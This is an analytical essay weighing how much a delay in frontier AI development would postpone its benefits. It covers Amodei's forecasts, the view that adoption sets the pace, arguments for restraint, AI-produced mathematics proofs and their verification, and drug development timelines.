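Software development shows both the limit and the workaround. In February 2026, AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic. Yet in an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If AI writes nearly all the code and the company moves only 20% faster, most of the company's time must go to other things. By November the evaluation group METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The first figure is a chief executive's estimate and the second an outside assessment, so the rise is only rough evidence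 that AI was getting past the earlier obstacles. Software is also an easy case, because its experiments run on computers.

### When the clock starts

Amodei counts his 5 to 10 years from the day powerful AI exists, which he calls "the starting gun" in the interview with Patel. After that, somebody has to discover each cure, manufacture it, get it through regulation and deliver it to patients. He notes that even the Covid vaccine took a year and a half to reach everyone.

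The model's arrival date still matters because these slow steps come after it, like the fixed lag between launch and cures in Bostrom's case. If powerful AI makes research ten times as fast, the earlier rule for ordinary progress gives a pass-through of 0.9, so delaying powerful AI by a year would postpone the whole compressed century by almost eleven months.

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the trends in AI scaling continued for only another year or two. Counting from there, the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2038. At a pass-through of 0.9, the "extra year or two" that he asked for in September would push that date back by 11 to 22 months. Someone who doesn't know whether a cure will come in 2032 or 2038 would still, on average, wait almost a year longer for each year of delay.

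The extra time would also come when a delay holds back many of the benefits, because Amodei wants it before models reach critical levels of capability. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he says the level that worries him for civilisation as a whole is powerful AI, defined as in his essay on the benefits. The dangers and the cures would therefore arrive with the same model, and a delay would hold off both. Slowing down after that point would hold back far fewer benefits, because scientists could already use the powerful model and, by his own reasoning, a still more intelligent one would soon be limited by a shortage of other things to work with. The later delay still wouldn't be better overall if the purpose is to prepare for the dangers before they arrive.

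Amodei does treat delay as harmful. In his September essay, he recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure just a few years later, and he writes that failing to build AI "deprives humanity of benefits". But when he describes what Anthropic has lost through caution, he mostly talks about its business. In November, he said that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile Tech Trenches blog post, quotes an October message in which he said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

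The lead a company loses by waiting is a poor measure of what patients lose. If Anthropic waits while a competitor releases an equally good model, Anthropic loses its lead, but a hospital can buy the competitor's model. If every company waits together, no company loses its lead, but the hospital can't buy such a model from anyone. Amodei hopes to coordinate the whole industry so that developers get time for safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Companies would lose less this way than by slowing down alone, but patients would feel the delay more.

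The loss also depends on what people do with the extra time. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, Amodei wants companies to use it to improve internal operations, align models with human intentions, understand how models work inside, and do testing. None of this would build a laboratory or prepare a clinic to run trials. Hospitals and governments could do that in the meantime, as in the example of the improving laboratories, but they would have to make that decision separately.

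### Fast adoption and slow places

Amodei expects a second lag, between the arrival of a capable model and its wide use. In the interview he guesses that trillions of dollars in revenue might follow powerful AI within one or two years, or perhaps five. He thinks AI will spread faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast".

Patel suspects that people blame slow diffusion when the models are not good enough. He points out that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is a nuisance and new employees take months to learn the job. An AI could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and a company that found one good AI worker could copy it. If AI were as capable as a person, it should therefore be easier to hire.

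Amodei answers with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can set it up very easily, but small start-ups still adopt it many months before large companies do. In a large company, lawyers have to approve it, security staff have to check it, and a senior manager has to understand why the company should spend $50 million and then explain the plan to people two levels down.

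Patel and Amodei could both be right about different customers. If Patel is right, a better model shortens the lag because it needs less supervision and fewer changes to the way people work. If Amodei is right, lawyers take about as long to approve a better model as a worse one. But Amodei also says that businesses are taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process for Claude Code, which they didn't do for his company's less compelling products, so quality seems to speed up adoption somewhat.

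Amodei also bases Anthropic's spending on his belief in a lag. A company has to order data centres one or two years ahead. He says Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought a trillion dollars a year of computing for 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion. He therefore orders less than he would if he were sure the revenue would arrive on schedule. These decisions make his belief in a lag more credible than a remark in an essay would. The smaller orders also mean that chips could be scarce if demand comes early.

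Drug approval worries Amodei more than slow customers. He thinks AI will discover drugs so quickly that "the pipeline will get jammed up". If regulators approve 50 drugs a year today and could manage at most 100, an AI that designs 500 a year would only double the number that patients get. Delaying that AI by a year would mean patients miss 50 drugs, or six months of approvals at the new rate. If regulators could handle all 500, patients would miss 450, or almost eleven months of approvals. Reforming approval therefore makes AI more valuable and delay more harmful.

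Amodei is less confident about poor countries. He thinks inventing technology has obviously high returns to intelligence, whereas economic development also depends on institutions, corruption and what people will accept. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. Some treatments would make this easier. For example, a malaria vaccine that people need only once is much simpler to distribute than a drug they need at every infection. But he tells Patel that polio persists in remote places after half a century of vaccines, and that delivery to poor countries is the part he thinks won't happen on its own.

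Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would raise sub-Saharan Africa's income per person from about $2,000 to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. At 20% a year, income per person would reach only about $5,000 after five years and would need the full ten to match China's. Population growth would slow the rise further.

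He points out that several East Asian economies sustained growth of about 10% a year in the late twentieth century under human planners. This makes such growth look achievable, but it also suggests that good economic advice was available before AI and that many governments didn't or couldn't take it. If a government wouldn't follow an AI's advice either, its citizens would lose very little of that half of the dream by getting the AI a year later. But a one-dose vaccine that AI invents and charities are ready to deliver would reach them nearly a year later.

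### Too cautious or too hopeful

Some people who expect powerful AI soon think Amodei's forecast is far too conservative. They object that he describes millions of AIs slightly better than the best humans, then treats the next 5 to 10 years as if AI would stop improving. They argue that successors far beyond human ability could design robots to run experiments around the clock or multiply the world's energy supply. In the production function, intelligence would then create more of the physical capacity it needs, and the limit on output would keep rising.

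Amodei answers in a footnote to the essay that AI probably will build more powerful AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because other inputs will be running short by then. This is a fair reply, but he assumes the shortages would persist even with something much cleverer than us working to end them, and the critics dispute how long they would last. In another footnote, he writes that the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society can absorb without extreme turbulence, so his forecast may partly reflect how fast he thinks people should let change happen.

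Amodei takes seriously the concern that limited data and social obstacles might leave superhuman intelligence with little to add. He credits it to the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias, though he doesn't think either fully holds this view. Many biologists, he says, believe that AI can analyse their data better but can't produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that powerful AI would be a virtual biologist that plans experiments, directs robots or people to run them, and invents new measurement methods.

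That answers the complaint about data analysis, since a scientist who runs experiments produces data, but it doesn't make cells divide faster. The more serious disagreement is with Niko McCarty, a biologist who writes about the field's methods and finds experiments more limiting than Amodei does. Amodei himself says that a single step can take days or weeks with cells, months with animals and years with people. If such waiting takes up half of research time and AI cannot avoid it, research can at most double in speed.

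The estimated effect of a delay changes much more if the critics who find Amodei too optimistic about AI are right than if those who find him too cautious are. With the tenfold speed-up he implies, delaying powerful AI by a year sets research back 10.8 months. A hundredfold speed-up would raise that to 11.9 months, only about a month more, while a mere doubling would lower it to six. Anyone estimating how a delay would affect medicine should therefore focus less on how intelligent AI might become and more on how much laboratory waiting it could remove.

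Most of AI's value may also come from outside biology. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues that AI will create most of its value by automating ordinary work throughout the economy, and much less by speeding up research. If so, the benefits would arrive gradually. A model that can handle insurance claims is useful before any model can do the work of a Nobel laureate, and each improvement would let AI do a few more tasks. A delay at any stage would therefore postpone some benefits.

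But ordinary work has its own shortages. Kording and Marinescu note that 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the pandemic, which gives a rough idea of how much work needs no physical presence. If that work has 60% of the weight in the simple formula and AI does all of it instantly, output rises to 2.5 times its original level and then stops. It could rise further if workers replaced by AI moved into physical jobs, as they do in Kording and Marinescu's model. Beyond that, further growth would depend on robots, which Kording and Marinescu expect to improve much more slowly than AI.

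## The view that adoption sets the pace and released models are enough for years

Amodei expects powerful AI to spread through the economy within a few years of its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who divide AI into methods, applications and adoption, expect it to take decades. They argue that if adoption is the slow part, how fast companies improve their models matters much less than most people assume.

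Some people who want to slow frontier development claim that released models already offer more than anyone will manage to use for years. This claim often appears alongside the claim that adoption sets the pace, but neither implies the other. Hospitals might be slow to adopt any new technology, and today's models might also be too unreliable to be worth adopting. Or today's models might have enormous unused value that a few well-designed products could spread within months.

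### Why adoption might take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish adoption, one person's or company's decision to use a technology, from diffusion, the wider process by which its use spreads. Diffusion may require new laws or changes to how companies are organised.

Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes are serious. The two authors had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Complex models are harder to test, as hospitals found with a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results could partly reflect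 diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Organisations also have to change before they benefit much from a technology. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

AI developers often need to learn from real use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But this took over two decades because a car's mistakes can kill people. Much of the knowledge in a company is also not written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each company.

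Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's effects would come slowly even if progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". They call the speed of that progress "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". If they are right, pass-through would be close to 0.

They defended this in September 2025 in a guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Better models, they argue, won't remove the barriers to diffusion. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick. In law and science, competition can absorb the gains. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a case file twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

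Neither author concludes that AI companies should slow down. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said that AI safety doesn't require extraordinary steps such as a pause, and that he expects the same patterns to hold even if AI begins to improve itself. A May 2026 post on the former AI Snake Oil newsletter warns that restricting what companies can release may cut the public off from beneficial uses. These opinions are consistent, because if adoption sets the pace, a pause in training postpones few benefits, while a ban on releasing a finished model stops people from starting to adopt it.

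### Slow adoption is not always later adoption

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence shows that adoption takes a long time. As with the earlier adoption curve, this implies low pass-through from faster development to earlier benefits only if the slow work of adoption can proceed before the model is available.

Reorganising a business fits that condition well, because people can start with the models they already have. Air traffic control reform can also go ahead or stall regardless of what AI companies are training.

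The need for safety testing counts against this view. If a hospital needs three years to check a sepsis model on its own patients, and the model arrives a year late, the checks will finish a year late. The hospital could collect test cases and agree on standards in advance, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist. So where AI must be tested for use in dangerous settings, which is one of the strongest barriers in Narayanan and Kapoor's account, a delay in the model would often delay its use by the same amount.

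If AI improves by learning from use, the effect of a pause in training depends on whether further progress must wait for deployment. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a critical reading of the essay, takes it to mean that people must widely deploy each round of AI progress before the next can happen. A developer that paused training for a year would then lose little, as long as its customers kept using the current model and it kept learning from them. But the blog also raises the possibility that an AI trained to be superb at coding would pick up general skills, such as planning, and would need little feedback to do well in other fields. In that case, developers would not have to wait for deployment, and a pause would delay progress.

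Narayanan and Kapoor therefore make a good case that organisations are slow to adopt AI, but their reasons do not fully support their broader claim that how fast AI methods improve does not matter.

### What released models could still do

AI as Normal Technology reports that "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI released GPT-5 with a switcher that chose the type of model automatically. Much of that gain came from better product design, which a company can also improve during a pause in frontier training.

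Guthmann turns this kind of example into a testable claim by asking how much a halt in frontier training would lower growth in capabilities and GDP. In his scenario, work on software and company organisation continues, and the weights of Fable or Astra, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, become public, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Each team may retrain its copy with perhaps a hundredth of the original training compute per year.

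Capabilities might grow far more slowly while GDP hardly changed, and anyone who thinks the unused capability of released models is enough for years has to believe this would happen. Guthmann's scenario also favours that belief because everyone in it can use the best models, whereas in a real pause a company might keep its best model to itself.

Even with a large stock of unused capability, a pause can delay benefits, depending on what limits adoption. Suppose released models could provide benefits worth 100 a year, of which people currently get 20. Frontier progress normally raises the possible benefits by 10 a year, but it stops for one year and then resumes at its old pace. If people take up a tenth of the unused potential each year, the pause slows adoption a little because it leaves less potential to take up. If the limit is trained staff, who can add benefits worth only 8 a year, the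 smaller stock makes no difference.

| Time since the pause began | Benefits are late by, if people take up a tenth of the unused potential each year | Benefits are late by, if staff can add only 8 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | under 1 month | nothing |
| 5 years | 5 months | nothing |
| 10 years | 8 months | nothing |
| 20 years | almost 11 months | nothing |

If staff are the limit, even a ten-year pause would not delay the benefits, because staff would spend all ten years putting existing capability to use. Under the other assumption, the pause looks harmless after a year, but the benefits eventually fall almost a full year behind. Early figures after a pause could therefore look reassuring under either assumption.

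The staff-limited case also leaves out people who have already adopted AI. A company that has connected its customer records to one model can often switch to the next with little effort and benefit from the improvement almost at once. Slower development would delay that benefit, even if other companies had yet to make full use of existing models. How much the company would lose depends on how much better the new model is at its tasks.

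Some capability may also go unused because it is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which an AI can do a task well on average but fails too often for anyone to depend on it. They discussed this with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world very quickly. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, both groups wrote that it wouldn't greatly surprise them if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029.

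If a travel agency doesn't use an AI it has because one booking in fifty goes wrong, teaching its staff to use AI won't help much. Software that checks every booking might help, and Guthmann's scenario allows for such software. If that doesn't work, the agency needs a better model, and the current one has less unused capability than you would expect from its test scores.

### Small losses and losses worth accepting

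In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, Emma Pierson wrote that she was hoping for delays, even though she has a personal interest in faster medical research. Pierson is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Amodei was once her mentor. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of cancer, and she had her ovaries removed at 35.

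She doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. An AI can play as many games of chess as it needs, but cancer researchers have limited data, clinical trials take time, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She also considers existing AI "formidable and underused". Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data. Now they describe the analysis they want in plain English and AI carries it out, and one of them recently made a medical discovery with its help.

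Other laboratories could copy her students today, so this is real unused capability. Her example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is harder to interpret. It has not yet revolutionised drug development, perhaps because chemists have been slow to exploit it, or perhaps because finding a protein's shape was never the slowest part of making a drug. More time with AlphaFold would help in the first case but do little in the second, where chemists need faster trials or an AI that can predict something else, such as how a drug will behave in the body.

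Pierson is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, and writes that she would cheer for more powerful models if this were their only effect. AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) summarises her as arguing that a cure is unlikely to come soon enough to outweigh the broader risks. So she expects a delay to harm cancer patients somewhat, though probably not much in the near future, and accepts that harm because of the broader risks. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, doubts the benefit itself. In an interview for Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*, she disputes that even superintelligence could solve cancer in the way AI companies describe.

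The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, favours restraint. He concedes that it "isn't costless", because it delays whatever benefits only the more dangerous kinds of AI can provide. Some advocates of restraint hope that narrower or less independent AI tools could safely supply most of the benefits, but Carlsmith thinks they underestimate how much people would have to give up. Even so, he thinks a well-coordinated world would probably delay superintelligence by at least a few years to make it safer.

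He bases his estimate of the harm from delay on the roughly 0.75% of the world's population who die each year. Even if safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would benefit people alive today if the delay lowered their risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. He thinks safety work could easily lower the risk that much, at least for the first few years, and he also wants to give future generations a lot of weight.

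Carlsmith's figure of 0.75% is less than a third of the 2.5% in Bostrom's basic model. It is closer to the actual death rate during a short delay, since much of the world's population is young. Over several decades, the death rate among people alive today would rise well above 0.75% as they aged. Carlsmith adds that weaker AI tools could lower death rates during the delay. If they did, the unused capability of released models would make waiting less harmful, even for someone who expects enormous benefits from superintelligence.

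The AI Futures Project wants a longer delay than Carlsmith's few years. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) called on 1 December for an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks many years of slower progress are necessary to make the risks very small. He does not claim that this would involve little sacrifice. The group expects advanced AI to matter more than any earlier technology, which implies that a long delay would postpone large benefits.

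Lifland also estimates the delay that milder rules would cause at the frontier. Amodei's recommended wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume that the waiting periods continue until the AI in question arrives. They measure delays to capabilities, so if much of the lag before people benefit overlaps with these delays, the benefits would be delayed by less.

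### If AI could do the work of deployment

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that a sufficiently capable AI could do the work of adoption itself. With electric motors, people had to redesign the factory, train its workers and discover by trial and error which layout worked. Such an AI could study a company's records, write the missing software, test the result, teach the staff to use it and prepare the documents for the regulator. If it were as reliable as a good employee, the company would not need to reorganise around its weaknesses, and millions of copies could do the same for other companies at once. The decades that electricity and computers took to spread would then be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

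In a related objection, the post *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show that AI is like past technologies.

If the reply is right, the unused capability of existing models is a much weaker reason not to worry about delay. An AI that could remove the obstacles to its own deployment could also help people use older models properly, so delaying it would postpone its own benefits and some of the benefits that today's models could already provide.

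In their joint essay for Asterisk, both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology and spread fairly gradually until "strong AGI" exists. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper, including learning and adapting to new situations. Both also accept that if someone developed and deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all.

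Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about how strong AGI could come to exist. The first three think progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research, and when the essay appeared their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory can build it simply by making models larger. They think an AI would have to learn from the real world, which would limit how fast it improved. They expect that much of the slow process of diffusion would already have happened by the time an AI could deploy itself everywhere.

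Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their 2025 guide that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. That is well short of an AI that builds its successors alone, but it is a step towards recursive self-improvement.

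Even if both groups are right about the next few years, a pause during those years could do harm later. Suppose strong AGI would arrive in 2033 and AI companies stop work throughout 2027. People would miss only some ordinary improvements that year, as both groups would expect. But if the pause also delayed strong AGI to 2034, and strong AGI could deploy itself, most of the loss would come seven years after the pause began.

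An AI that deploys itself still has to wait for other people's decisions. Suppose an organisation has begun a ten-year reform with today's models, with six years of work and four years of waiting for decisions spread evenly throughout. An advanced AI then does the remaining work ten times as fast, but the decisions take as long as before. If the reform continues at its original pace until the AI arrives, delaying the AI by a year would postpone the end of the reform by about six and a half months. If decisions accounted for nine of the ten years, the same delay would postpone it by only about one month. If decisions accounted for four years but the AI could also halve the time they take, the delay would postpone it by almost nine months.

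Air traffic control is a hard case for the reply. An AI could design a new system, write its software and plan the changeover hour by hour, but a government would still have to pay for it, controllers would have to accept new ways of working, and somebody would have to take responsibility for safety. If officials already know broadly what to do and haven't done it, a better plan may change very little.

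AI could shorten some decisions by making a reform so cheap or so clearly safe that fewer people object. Amodei's customers took shortcuts in their usual purchasing process to get Claude Code. This suggests that a good enough product can speed up a decision, although buying a programming tool is much easier than reforming a public agency. Competition can also get around an organisation that refuses to change. An old accounting firm that ignores AI can lose clients to a new firm built around AI, but an airline can't move its flights to a rival air traffic control service. The reply is therefore strongest in competitive industries with few legal restrictions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where a single institution has to agree.

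Some of these limits may exist because people want them. Both groups oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including government decision-making. The *AI 2027* group thinks people might hand over important decisions later, after rigorous proof that an AI is safe. Until then, people will make those decisions at their own pace. If they start deciding before a model arrives, its late release would postpone the outcome very little, but if they wait to see the model first, it would postpone the outcome by the full delay.

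## Mathematics and medicine: how much of the work a better model shortens

A mathematician needs little besides thought to prove a theorem, so a delay in frontier AI development should postpone results in mathematics by nearly as long. A chemist with an idea for a drug still has to test it on animals and then on patients, and better thinking doesn't make their bodies respond faster.

### From 5% to 98% in fourteen months

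FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems with known answers, which Epoch AI uses to compare models. When it launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems (13%), and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed 98% for its newest model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

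Some of that rise may come from repairs to the test. The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) shows that Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven in June 2026. Models could have answered the faulty problems correctly only by luck. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. That doesn't seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 55% of the problems Epoch had kept from OpenAI and 25% of the 28 OpenAI had access to.

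These problems all had known answers, so solving them benefits nobody directly. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, chosen for their interest and difficulty from 652 that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind or inspired. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them (3%), although it had solved nearly all the problems in the earlier test. Later models therefore still had many open problems to solve.

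One of those successors may already have done much of it. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Computing on this scale is cheap, judging by OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which puts the tokens needed to find ten earlier results at roughly $2,000 in total.

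Mathematicians got these proofs without having access to the model. A delay in public release therefore sets them back less than a delay in training would, as long as the company publishes the model's results. A hospital can't benefit in the same way from a model it isn't allowed to use with its own patients.

### Who checks 722 manuscripts

Within a day of the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Liu counts another fourteen that OpenAI revised within days. He also checked eleven OpenAI preprints with OSVerify, an AI tool from the group of projects he works on. It found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision.

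Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, similarly expects most results in the whole collection to prove correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He worries most about the proofs that lack a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Roughly 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026).

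The computer confirms that a Lean proof establishes the statement written in its code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement matches the one in the paper. For example, one of OpenAI's manuscripts requires a certain geometric object to be two-dimensional, but its Lean version omits that condition. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) points out the omission, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its documentation. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) calls this matching a second bottleneck, which appears as Lean code becomes easier to produce.

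In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down, and published a Lean proof with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one from the one in OpenAI's written proof, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

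Independent checks have so far covered only a small part of the October collection. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) surveyed 38 of the 372 families and labelled 19 as having their main result in Lean. The labels came from files and descriptions, so they don't show that anyone compiled the code and confirmed all 19.

Checking can also be very quick. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was 17 million lines of Lean. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it, several independent programs had checked it, and the Lean community had certified it as correct, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

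This took a day because specialists had already written the hypothesis in Lean, checked the wording and put it in a shared library. Most of the October results lacked this preparation. Mathematicians could spend a pause in frontier training adding definitions to that library, just as a hospital could tidy its records before a better model arrived.

If experts can properly check 200 manuscripts a year, the October collection would keep them busy for more than three and a half years. A year's delay in the next model would not reduce the total of trustworthy results until that queue ran out, because experts would check 200 a year either way. But mathematicians don't check manuscripts in order. They turned first to the Riemann hypothesis, and if only the latest model could have proved it, a year's delay in that model would have delayed the certified proof by a year. Pass-through can therefore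 be close to 1 for the best results even when it is close to 0 for the number of results checked.

Understanding a proof takes even longer. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that nobody can read 17 million lines, so it will be some time before mathematicians can use the ideas in the proof elsewhere. Some of the October papers are far shorter, but experts still can't understand them. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one senior mathematician found a paper on a favourite problem so unintelligible that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin".

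A few results may change little even once everyone accepts them. In October, OpenAI claimed its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, is mathematically sound. Many physicists had assumed this for decades because the theory's predictions match experiments. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private for about a month while checking it. The blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock* disputes that the material solves even half of the official prize problem.

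Better software around an existing model can do some of what a new model would do. In one of Liu's cases, twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in a draft number theory proof. OSVerify, which uses one AI agent to propose possible errors and another to judge whether each is real, then found one while running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test on university competition problems with a deliberately weak model, OSVerify caught 70% of wrong solutions, compared with 38% when the same model voted sixteen times. Both methods rejected at most 5% of correct solutions.

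Something similar happens when AI looks for proofs. GPT-5.5 Pro failed to solve a combinatorics problem, but many copies of GPT-5.5 solved it in about five days when Liu and his colleagues organised them like a research group. Liu chose these examples and helped build the tools, so the examples probably make the method look better than it is. They still show that models companies had already released had unused capability, even in a field where a new model was also producing hundreds of results.

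### The road from target to patient

Most drugs work by acting on a target, usually a protein that plays a part in the disease. Once scientists have picked a target, chemists look for a molecule that affects it and adjust the molecule until it is potent and safe enough to test. Tests on cells and animals follow, then three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 gives the first good sign of whether the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or the usual treatment in many more patients.

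*How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives the standard estimates of how long this takes. The last column is a judgement about AI and does not come from the paper.

| Stage | Typical length | Share that succeed | What a better model could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% | Much shorter |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1 year | 69% | Somewhat shorter, fewer surprises |
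| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 54% | Likelier to succeed |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 34% | Likelier to succeed, if the target is better |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 70% | Quicker recruitment, same follow-up |
| Review and launch | 1.5 years | 91% | Quicker paperwork |

These stages add up to 13.5 years, and only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The figures are old, but the industry association BIO later found an even lower success rate, about 8%, for 2011 to 2020. Choosing the target comes before these stages and has no typical length, since the research behind it may go back decades.

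If a model could design a perfect molecule in an afternoon and change nothing else, the drug would take nine years to develop instead of 13.5. That is 1.5 times as fast, far short of the tenfold acceleration Amodei expects for biology as a whole. To speed up development much more, AI would have to make trials succeed more often or take less time.

A higher success rate could help a lot even if no trial finished sooner. If better targets raised the share of drugs that pass phase 2 from 34% to 50%, about 17 of every hundred drugs entering trials would be approved, instead of 12. For a disease with one new candidate a year, the average wait until a successful candidate enters trials would fall from eight and a half years to under six. If the model that made this possible arrived a year later, the average wait would be between three and four months longer.

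There is a little evidence on whether AI raises success rates. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate, and four of ten had passed phase 2. With so few trials, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so these drugs might be doing better or worse than average. The phase 1 result fits the idea that AI is good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties, but it takes phase 2 results to show whether AI is good at choosing targets.

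Much also depends on which drugs count as AI-discovered. Takeda reported in December 2025 that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in phase 3. Its designers used physics simulations along with machine learning, and biologists already knew the target, so its success is better evidence for computer-aided chemistry than for AI discovering how a disease works. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of Google DeepMind's work on protein shapes, has some of the best models for this kind of work but has still been delayed. It had hoped to have a drug in human trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was talking about the end of 2026.

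### One drug, seven years so far

Rentosertib is the best-known test of AI drug discovery, because AI helped choose both the target, a protein called TNIK, and the molecule. Insilico Medicine is developing it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Insilico's software helps pick TNIK as a target |
| February 2021 | The company chooses the molecule, after about 18 months |
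| November 2021 | First volunteers take it |
| 2023 | Phase 2a begins in China |
| June 2025 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the phase 2a results |
| July 2026 | Insilico begins phase 3 |

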